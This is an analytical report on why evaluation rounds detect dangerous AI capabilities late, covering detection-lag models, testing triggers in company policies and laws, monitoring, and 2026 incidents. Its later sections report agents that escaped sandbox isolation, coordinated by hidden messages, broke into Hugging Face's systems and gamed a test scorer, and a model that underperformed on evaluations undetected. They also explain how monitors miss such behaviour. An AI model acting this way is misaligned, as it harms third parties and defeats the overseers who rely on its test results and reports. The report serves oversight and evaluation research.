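The weaker suite does surprisingly well in the first row. It is unlikely to detect the crossing immediately, but it has more chances as danger rises through five more levels that are tested equally well. If testing drops off above level 6, most of those later chances disappear, and the suite misses the crossing about 40 per cent of the time.

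Its average lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27 even though the testing is worse. The average covers only the crossings that testers find, and many that they would have found late now go unnoticed. If every miss counted as a lag of five units, the average would rise from 1.8 to 2.8 with the weaker suite. A developer that reports only how quickly it found its known problems could therefore appear to improve as its tests get worse.

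The estimate also becomes misleading above level 6. As the true level rises from 6 to 10, the stronger suite's average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4. Anyone who saw only the results would think progress had slowed. Bova and colleagues warn about this case in one of their policy scenarios, where funding for new tests has fallen and measured danger is growing more slowly. The results alone can't show whether the slowdown is real.

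In the third row, testers concentrate on severe dangers. When danger crosses the threshold, their average estimate is only 1.1 instead of 5, though they will probably detect the crossing eventually. The estimate then rises sharply once danger passes level 6. If no tests covered a range around the threshold, the chance of detection would stay at zero until danger reached the top of that range.

The stronger suite loses its entire advantage in the last row. Bova and colleagues report only that the miss probability exceeds 80 per cent when the threshold lies beyond the drop, which is consistent with a threshold near 8. A positive result can prove that the threshold has been crossed only if it comes from a test above the threshold, so even excellent tests at level 5 can't show that a system has crossed a threshold at 8.

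Something similar has happened to METR's software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that the current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a developer used these tasks to watch for the 40-hour threshold from the earlier example, that threshold would lie well beyond the drop.

Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. With a threshold of 4 instead of 5, the weaker suite in the second row would miss the crossing 25 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent, because one more unit of good tests would count. An alert threshold helps for the same reason.

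### What carries over to the next round

Suppose a company tests a system at level 6 and later tests its successor at level 7 with the same suite. Bova and colleagues assume that every test that could have come out positive the first time gives the same result the second time, so only the tests between levels 6 and 7 provide new information. The probability that none of these comes out positive is exp(−∫ r), with the integral taken from 6 to 7. In that case, the estimate stays where it was. Otherwise, it moves to somewhere between 6 and 7.

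A footnote describes an alternative in which testers treat the old estimate as a lower bound and give every test above it a fresh chance. The paper describes this as natural but usually uses persistence because it makes the lag and the miss probability easier to calculate and interpret.

The choice makes a large difference to the results. Suppose the company runs a round as danger reaches each of the levels 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The probability that the weaker suite misses the crossing in every round would be:

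| Weaker suite | Old results persist | Every test gets a fresh chance |
|---|---|---|
| good at every level | 8% | 0.06% |
| good only up to level 6 | 41% | 3% |

If results persist, extra rounds with the same suite can lead to an earlier discovery but can't change whether it eventually happens. This case matches the persistent misses in the screening examples, while the alternative matches misses due to chance.

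Results on a single system often seem to be persistent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across several generations, however, assuming persistence seems too pessimistic, because it implies that a system at level 10 still fails a level 5 test that its much weaker predecessor happened to fail. The true probability of a miss likely lies between the two columns.

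Bova and colleagues assume that the results of new tests are independent of the old ones, so new tests provide another chance to detect a crossing, even at old levels. If the company added a second set of tests, as good as the weaker suite, between levels 5 and 6, the share of crossings still unnoticed at level 6 would fall from 61 to 37 per cent. The real gain would be smaller if the new tests shared a weakness with the old ones.

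### Dividing a budget

Testers with limited resources have two competing goals: tracking the current level of danger accurately and noticing when it crosses a distant threshold. If they knew exactly how dangerous the next system would be, they could put all their tests at that level and just below it. Bova and colleagues find that, without this knowledge, pursuing either goal alone can backfire.

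The first finding is that the bias keeps growing if testers build tests only for dangers near the current frontier, because they locate the frontier using estimates that are already too low. Suppose the true level is 6, the average estimate is 5.5, and testers expect danger to rise by one unit. They build tests up to level 6.5, but the next system is at level 7. If the average estimate is always half a unit below the highest test level, it is now 6.0, a full unit too low. After another such round, it is 1.5 units too low. Relying on past trends also makes testers slow to notice if danger starts to rise faster.

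The second finding is that testers who look only for the threshold crossing miss the trend leading up to it. They then have less time to prepare safeguards, and may even cut their spending because nothing seems to be happening. If they have also set the threshold too high, harm could occur before their tests reveal the danger. This is especially likely if several moderate capabilities are more dangerous together than separately.

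Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between the two kinds of test, but they don't say which split is best. They assume that a given amount of money buys the same sensitivity at any level. Under that assumption, we can use the formulas to compare four ways to spend a budget that would pay for the weaker suite.

| Where the tests are | Average estimate when the true level is 5 | Crossing missed by level 10 | Average lag if found |
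|---|---|---|---|
| spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 3.2 | 8% | 1.55 |
| all below 5 | 4.0 | 100% | none found |
| all from 5 to 7.5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.48 |
| half below 5, half from 5 to 7.5 | 3.2 | 8% | 0.78 |

The divided suite tracks danger below the threshold as well as the even suite does and is equally likely to detect the crossing, but it takes half the time because its severe tests are right above the threshold. However, it has no tests above level 7.5, so it couldn't detect the crossing of a second threshold at level 8.

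Delay makes the problem harder. A company with five time steps left to build the upper half of the even suite must complete a fifth of the work in each step. If it starts when only two steps remain, it must work two and a half times as fast. It also has fewer past measurements to use in deciding where the next tests should go, so it is more likely to spend the money on tests at the wrong levels.

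Competition between developers can produce this situation even when testing starts well. In one simulation, a developer invests heavily in tests at first, then cuts back under market pressure. The bias shrinks for a while because the early tests cover capability levels that its systems haven't reached yet. Then, just past the threshold, the systems exceed the levels the tests cover, the bias grows suddenly, and the crossing will probably go unnoticed. Bova and colleagues point out that the early accuracy could lead people to think they understand the danger well.

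One of their suggestions doesn't require a larger budget. When danger seems to be rising slowly and steadily, testers should build new tests near the threshold and write down in advance what results to expect if their estimates are right and what to expect if the estimates are too low. They can then shift resources based on which prediction comes true.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The numbers in these examples are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues tried to work out r(y) from real evaluations, including METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, but left the task to future work. Those evaluations report success rates on groups of tasks. To convert these rates into a sensitivity at a known level of danger, testers would need to combine different suites into one indicator, allow for false positives, and run experiments on how accurate each test is.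 The rate of false negatives may also change as systems improve.

The qualitative results depend less on exact values. Any suite whose sensitivity declines above some level will underestimate systems that pass that level, and no suite can show that a threshold has been crossed without tests above it. The very low miss probabilities are less reliable because they assume that each test has an independent chance of detecting the crossing. Under that assumption, the stronger suite misses the crossing about once in 22,000 cases. A shared cause of failure, like the one in the earlier three-test example, would raise that to at least 15 per cent.

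The assumption of no false positives is also hard to defend when an estimate is based on the single highest result. Claude Opus 4.6's misleading code-speed result would have placed the model above the threshold, and no later test could have lowered the estimate.

Measurement noise causes a similar problem. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market in which a developer's published score is the highest of all its noisy measurements so far. They study how benchmark design affects the market, not dangerous capabilities, but the same scoring rule could distort capability estimates. If testers measured an unchanged system ten times with normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. With real tests, the estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and more rounds would push it upwards.

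Whether danger fits on one scale depends on how much the scale has to cover. Some evidence supports a general scale of ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single common factor accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores on a set of economic benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks to place AI systems' ability and the tests' difficulty on one scale, which is close to what the equations require. However, its method for detecting sudden accelerations often raised false alarms on artificial data, so even a good common scale may not show clearly when danger starts to rise faster.

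But a developer needs to know about particular dangers, which may not track general ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined fields such as scientific questions, computer use and self-driving, and found broadly similar growth, though the individual results are noisy. The levels were very different, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss helped far more in biology than in hacking, which suggests that dangerous skills also differ in level. Giving each danger its own scale and its own r(y) would be more realistic, but it would still leave out threats that require a combination of skills. Bova and colleagues list the relationship between several scales as an open question.

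The true level y_t, like any measured capability, has to refer to a stated set of tools and a stated budget. A rate that drops to zero above some level can represent a suite with poor elicitation, such as Heron's March tests.

The estimate is a lower bound on danger, but a developer that wants to release a system usually needs an upper bound. Bova and colleagues think a small change could let their method estimate what a system can't do, though they have not worked out that change.

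### Adding real costs and a real trend

The most direct extension, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), replaces invented rates with METR's finding that time horizons double every seven months. It uses this to predict how likely an AI system will be to succeed at tasks of each length, at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. The capability threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours.

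The cost of an evaluation depends on the length of its tasks. In METR's data, when a task takes a person twice as long, running an AI system on it costs roughly twice as much. Bova defines a full evaluation as one that covers every length from tasks with a 90 per cent chance of success to tasks with a 10 per cent chance. Testers who can't afford it leave out the longest, most expensive tasks first. Half the budget therefore covers tasks up to roughly half the maximum length, and a quarter of the budget covers tasks up to roughly a quarter of it. This differs from the earlier assumption that sensitivity costs the same at every level.

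Bova then simulates the evaluations many times and compares two ways of turning the results into an estimate. METR's method fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which success is 50 per cent. The other method, which represents ordinary practice, adds up success rates, with more weight on harder tasks. Its pass mark is the score that a system exactly at the threshold would get on the full evaluation.

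METR's method detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late, and in a growing share of simulations it didn't detect it before the period ended. The hardest tasks contribute the most to the score, so once budget cuts remove them, a system at the threshold can no longer reach the pass mark. METR's method fits a curve, which can be extended past the longest remaining task.

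The comparison probably makes METR's method look better than it is, because the simulated successes follow the same kind of curve that the method fits, and Bova gives every system the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably. A developer using the weighted score could also avoid some of the lag by lowering its pass mark whenever it removed hard tasks.

Real estimates are much less certain near the top of a suite. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It said the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction but grew as systems approached the limit of the tasks. The simulated threshold of 291 hours is 18 times the length at which METR now considers its measurements unreliable, so a developer would have to build much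 longer tasks before relying on the fitted curve there.

Bova proposes extending the model to include several scales of risk, staff costs and the time available before release. Bova also proposes measuring how much the shortfall from poor elicitation shrinks as researchers spend longer on a system. This would require testing the same system repeatedly with better and better methods, as the UK institute did during its two weeks of work on hacking software.

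## What triggers a new round in company policies and law

In Bova's simulation, testers run an evaluation every three months. Few real schedules are that simple. Under company policies and laws, a new round can start after effective compute grows by a certain amount, after a set period, before a planned release, at a new stage of development, or when the way people use a model suggests it can do more than its testers thought.

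Each of these triggers catches some changes and misses others. Suppose a company finishes a round on Heron on 1 January. In February, outside programmers publish better software for running Heron. In May, the company trains Heron further on programming problems, adding 2 per cent to its effective compute, and releases the updated version. In July, its staff begin using a new model with five times Heron's effective compute, and the company releases that model in October. The table shows when each trigger, used alone, would start a round that could catch each change.

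| Trigger | Better software, February | Extra training, May | Larger model, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| fourfold rise in effective compute | no round | no round | during training |
| every three months | 1 April | 1 July | 1 July if the rule covers unfinished models, otherwise 1 October |
| planned release | May, with the update | May, before release | October, after three months of staff use |
| new stage of development | May, with the update | May, before release | July, before staff use |
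| signs from use | when somebody notices | when somebody notices | only if the company monitors its staff's use |

The compute trigger works well for large training runs and can start a round before the run has finished, but it misses improvements that take little compute, such as better tools or a little fine-tuning. The timer is the only trigger in the table that guarantees a retest of a model the company hasn't changed, for example after outside software has improved or the price of running the model has fallen. That retest can come months late. A release trigger protects the public from untested updates but doesn't address what happens inside the company before release.

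### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's 2023 policy combined two of these triggers. It required the company to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. A training run that ended at 50 times the effective compute of the last tested model would have needed earlier rounds at 4 and 16 times that model's effective compute.

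The policy also called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute. If the tests could establish such a buffer, a model that passed one round would, at the next round, still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found when it reviewed the policy's first year. Its most recent round had finished three days after the three-month limit because the testers had used the time to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that it could not confidently predict such a buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities rose smoothly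 with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The new version of its policy required a full assessment if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic counted those six months by the calendar because it had no better way to measure the improvements.

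By the earlier formula for average detection lag, doubling the interval would have increased the lag if the three-monthly test already caught more than two-thirds of capable models, even if the new test were perfect. But the formula assumes that misses are independent, and those caused by missing elicitation techniques persist across rounds, which supports Anthropic's choice of a longer interval. The automated tests also reduced the risk of waiting, since a large gain could trigger a full assessment early.

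The 2024 wording also changed the fourfold trigger, so that Anthropic judged the gain from test scores. In principle, this could catch an improvement that took little computation, like the one from Heron's May training, but only if the automated tests were sensitive enough to show it. A developer can count training computation without having to elicit the model's capabilities.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk from all its deployed models together, so it has to return to older models whose tools may have improved. However, a report does not necessarily involve a new round of testing, and its value depends on how much of its evidence is new.

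Anthropic had already adopted another trigger, based on comparison with an older model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that model, saying that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research had become harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Like Anthropic's other comparisons between models, this trigger could miss a model that is stronger only in one dangerous speciality.

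The 2026 policy has gone through three more versions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. In May, the company refined its rules for updating its account of a single model's risks between regular reports.

### Changes that a reader can miss

Anthropic's short notice about the February version introduces the Risk Reports but omits what happened to the fourfold trigger. Such omissions are common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments by seven developers through successive versions of their safety policies and checked whether a reader of each company's own account could have learned what had changed. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the level that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company.

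Anthropic's February rewrite contained 86 material changes. For 31 of them, the company's announcement described the general kind of commitment involved but not what had happened to it, and it gave no indication of another 27. One of those 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. If a capability is on no one's list, there may be no test of it for a trigger to start.

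Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. Zhu found that when developers gave some account of a revision, 64 per cent of the material changes could not be fully identified from that account. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened a commitment.

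These percentages depend on judgements about what counts as announced. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less closely on whether the company had announced it. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe only the changes they had in mind.

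OpenAI has also dropped a compute trigger. Its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The 2025 version contains neither trigger, and its twelve-item changelog doesn't mention their removal.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, called for early-warning evaluations that would flag a model if it might reach a capability threshold before the next round. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

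Such an alert works only if the safety buffer covers the growth between rounds, but DeepMind promised an "adequate" buffer without giving its size. If the buffer covered only a threefold rise, a model just below the alert could cross the capability threshold halfway to the next round, even if the developer followed its schedule. To tell whether this could happen, an outsider would need to know the size of the buffer and how the company worked it out.

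A later revision made one threshold less precise. According to Zhu, DeepMind had described its threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new wording refers to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", although DeepMind said in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the example of a doubling, it is much less clear where a developer should set an alert so that it falls safely below the threshold.

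Other companies share DeepMind's weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies, and the median was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent. On risk analysis, which includes setting measurable limits, a policy combining the best practice of every company would have scored only 39 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Every round will miss a danger that doesn't resemble any test on the list, however well the companies time their rounds.

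These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company may test more often than its policy requires, and developers that release models often probably do.

### OpenAI's releases and updates

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't already address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Testing after such a change is useful because the change can make a model more dangerous without further training by the developer.

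Small updates and distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model, need testing if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount, but someone has to measure the increase first. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distills or compresses a model that it judged to be below High, the framework ordinarily requires no further safety measures for the new version unless there is reason to believe that capabilities have risen significantly. If testing missed a capability that would have put the original model at High, the mistaken verdict carries over to the new version.

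The framework sets no fixed interval for retesting an unchanged model. OpenAI says it watches for better elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Heron's February software could therefore lead to a new round at OpenAI, if the right person noticed it and thought it important enough.

Tying a round to a release also pressures testers to finish by the launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said that automation had helped to strike a good balance. Automated tests save time, but Anthropic's three-day delay suggests that elicitation still benefits from more time.

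An inconclusive result sometimes triggers another round, regardless of the schedule. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it then ran further evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. The company would have learned this later if it had treated the first result as negative and waited for the next release.

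OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company is also applying tougher safeguards as it scales up the training that follows a model's main training run.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to do a full risk assessment before they put a covered model on the market, and lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout its life. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. Together, these would cover most of the changes in the table, but each company chooses which to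 use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the new laws, gives two examples of trigger points: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. Neither is tied to a date or an amount of computation set in advance.

The Code has a timer of its own, though with exceptions. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if

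- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules for comparing models

The first exception depends on how well the company checks for change. Staff will miss the change made by Heron's February software if they look only for further training of the model, or if they rerun the old tests without that software. The second exception makes sense when a full assessment of the successor is about to begin, but people may keep using the older model after the successor appears, and the older model's report will not be updated.

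A company must also update the report when something undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further training, a new use or a serious incident. If the company changes a model deliberately, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. The Code would therefore cover Heron's extra training in May, provided the company recognised that the change was large enough to affect its conclusions.

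California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on the release trigger. When large developers release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

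The Act requires developers to publish a framework setting out their approach and to follow it, but doesn't specify which tests to run or how often. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as one. This could discourage precise promises, since a company that promised a round every three months would break its promise by being three days late, and could largely avoid that risk by promising to test "as appropriate" instead.

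The law defines serious harm more broadly than OpenAI does for its own thresholds. Under its legal framework, OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability increase could therefore matter under the law before it comes near one of the company's High thresholds.

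Both sets of rules also cover changes to the schedules. California gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. European signatories must review theirs at least once a year and send each update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that neither rule requires developers to list individual changes. Zhu also found no fall in unannounced changes after California's law took effect, though the comparison rests on only a few revisions. A list of every change, marked as stricter or looser, would let readers see at once that a developer had removed a testing trigger.

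Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor who comes once a year can check whether a company kept to its schedule, but will rarely be the first to discover a new capability.

Federal testing before release remains voluntary in the United States, and government testers get access to a model for up to 30 days. In that time they can run automated evaluations and have experts probe the model by hand, but they could not repeat the eight-week biology trial with novices. Evidence of that kind would have to come from an earlier checkpoint or after release.

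### Before anyone outside has access

In January 2025, METR argued that testing a model just before its public release comes too late. By then, somebody may have stolen the model or misused it inside the company, or the model may have caused harm while acting on its own. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability just before launch may have been exposed to these risks for months.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes several routes to harm. Staff often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards, and an insider could use one to carry out a cyberattack. Models also write much of the code that researchers use to build and test their successors, so a model could interfere by altering results without doing anything dramatic. According to Transformer, OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted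 to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, a change that would not trigger a new round of testing under a policy that requires one only at release.

One practical objection to requiring a full round before any internal use is that developers and expert testers need to use a model to find out what it can do. The sensible requirement is probably a sequence of smaller rounds, each completed before the company gives the model more access.

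OpenAI's policies have moved in that direction. Its 2025 framework already covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier, and it required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The company could also choose to test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggested a risk of severe harm. That choice depended on forecasts, which rely on trends that a model can far exceed, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

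In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case an aspiration and said the rules were still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a three-stage process. Models begin in research, where staff train and test them in isolated environments. They then move to internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work, and finally to release outside the company. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

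The reviewers consider both the model and its safeguards. During training, when they know least about how the model will behave, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains access to more systems, the reviewers need stronger evidence about its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

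For the larger Heron model, such a review would happen in July instead of October. But a review at the start of a stage covers only the model as it is then. If the company trains the model further during three months of internal use, or connects it to new tools, another trigger has to start the next round.

Outside evaluators can help here if they have access while the model is still changing. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send a team of six for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

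thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge, which was to give them the same access as employees. The first assessments are also mainly about inclination and safeguards. Apollo will ask whether training has encouraged models to work against their developer and whether anyone would notice if they did. This doesn't replace a capability round, though the same access to checkpoints would be useful for one.

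### Between rounds

Developers rely mostly on automated tests and monitoring to decide when a new round is due. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each of its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below all of them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical capability without ordering a deeper study. A capability that the automated tests miss may therefore never get a deeper study, although the group can order one at any time.

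Some testing goes on continuously. In its November account, OpenAI describes having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated training environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests the safeguards, but a success also provides evidence about the models' hacking skills, and it can come at any time.

Monitoring can cover far more use of a model than any round of testing. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described programs that filter requests and answers in real time, followed by a slower analysis in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. It also planned to reward people who reported new ways around its safeguards. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists similar automated filters alongside human review, and describes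 using what staff learn to improve the models' defences. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

A monitor can reveal a new capability without catching every attempt to use it. If it detects one hacking attempt in ten, and attempts are independent, it has a 96 per cent chance of flagging at least one out of 30. One flagged success would be enough to start a new round. But the first flag would come, on average, at the tenth attempt, and an attacker may have done serious damage by then.

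Most monitoring is designed to detect misuse, so it may also miss the best evidence of capability. If a security firm uses Heron to break into a client's network with permission, that isn't misuse, but the firm's success shows what Heron's developer wanted to learn in March. Developers could look for such successes among legitimate users, subject to users' privacy. They can't do this for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

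OpenAI adds that monitoring depends on how much a model reveals in its reasoning and actions. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan. If newer models reveal less, the number of alarms may fall while their capabilities rise, which would delay testing at companies that wait for an alarm before they test.

OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release to detect the use of AI to manipulate people, because it thinks tests before release are a poor way to assess many of these risks. That may well be true of political influence campaigns, which depend on accounts, audiences and repetition as much as on the model. But it means the first evidence that a model can manipulate people may come from its use after release.

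## What recent cases show about late discovery

Some of the most striking evidence about hacking in 2026 came from security alerts and old log files rather than test scores. These records showed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. Classifying such a case requires knowing what the previous round concluded, when the capability first appeared, and how someone found it.

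| Case | First dated sign | Recognised | Lag | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill | test results of early August | 7 August | days | the company's own tests |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days | a security alert |
| Anthropic models at an outside tester | April | disclosed 30 July | three to four months | a review of old test runs |
| agents in an AISI hacking test | 25 July | 28 July | up to three days | a security alert |
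| AISI's Zero Energy test | 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | published 1 December | up to 89 days | a harder test |

Only the first and last rows are mainly about how capable a model is. The other three are mostly about models using skills their testers already knew of, in ways the testers hadn't expected.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's verdicts on cyber capability are the best example of testing rounds working as intended. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model the company treated as High. On 7 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. The company confirmed the Critical verdict on 1 September and released the model two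 days later.

In the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra exploited these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, used fewer tokens, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser. Since OpenAI ran both models on the new test, the difference between them is unlikely to come from the test alone. This looks like interval emergence that OpenAI detected in a testing round before release.

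The High and Critical verdicts were 208 days apart, just under seven months. A company that tested every six months would have had one round between those dates, with a 14 per cent chance of a second. With yearly testing, it would have had a 43 per cent chance of no round. The true gap between the two levels may be shorter, because the February verdict was a precaution, or longer, if an earlier model had already crossed the High threshold.

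OpenAI found the capability because it tested Astra during development. A company that tested only in fixed rounds in April and October would have released Astra a month before testing it. Even so, OpenAI may have found the capability some time after Astra gained it. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, so some of that work had begun before it concluded that Astra had the capability. OpenAI gave the date of that conclusion but not the point in training at which Astra gained the capability.

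One result from the same release makes later negative verdicts less convincing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers told it to. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

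### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar scale on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for help with the test.

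OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour before. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It closed the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents set up a new way to exchange messages.

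The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 54 days after agents first reached the internet and eight days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

More frequent rounds would not have shortened this lag, because the agents broke in during a round. The delay occurred because people saw the signs but did not recognise what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) largely agrees, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

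The test scores would not have revealed the break-in either. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a model had obtained its answer. A cheat could therefore count as a success, and the attack on a real company did not affect the score.

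Testing probably didn't miss the individual skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had already rated the model as High, which covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The research model was still being tested, so the incident didn't contradict a final rating. Its willingness to attack a third party is a matter of inclination rather than capability.

The group's ability is harder to classify. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and OpenAI says that by pooling their work they did far more than any one agent could have. ExploitGym was set up to test agents one at a time, so if the group could carry out attacks at the Critical level, every round of testing would have missed it. The agents found unknown flaws in real systems and completed an attack without human direction, which resembles the definition of Critical. But whether their targets were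 hardened enough to qualify is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical before Astra.

It is also unclear how suddenly the behaviour appeared. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings and contacted each other more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. This suggests a gradual rise that a suitable monitor might have caught. However, OpenAI measured it with monitors it had improved after learning what to look for, so the trend might have been harder to see at the time.

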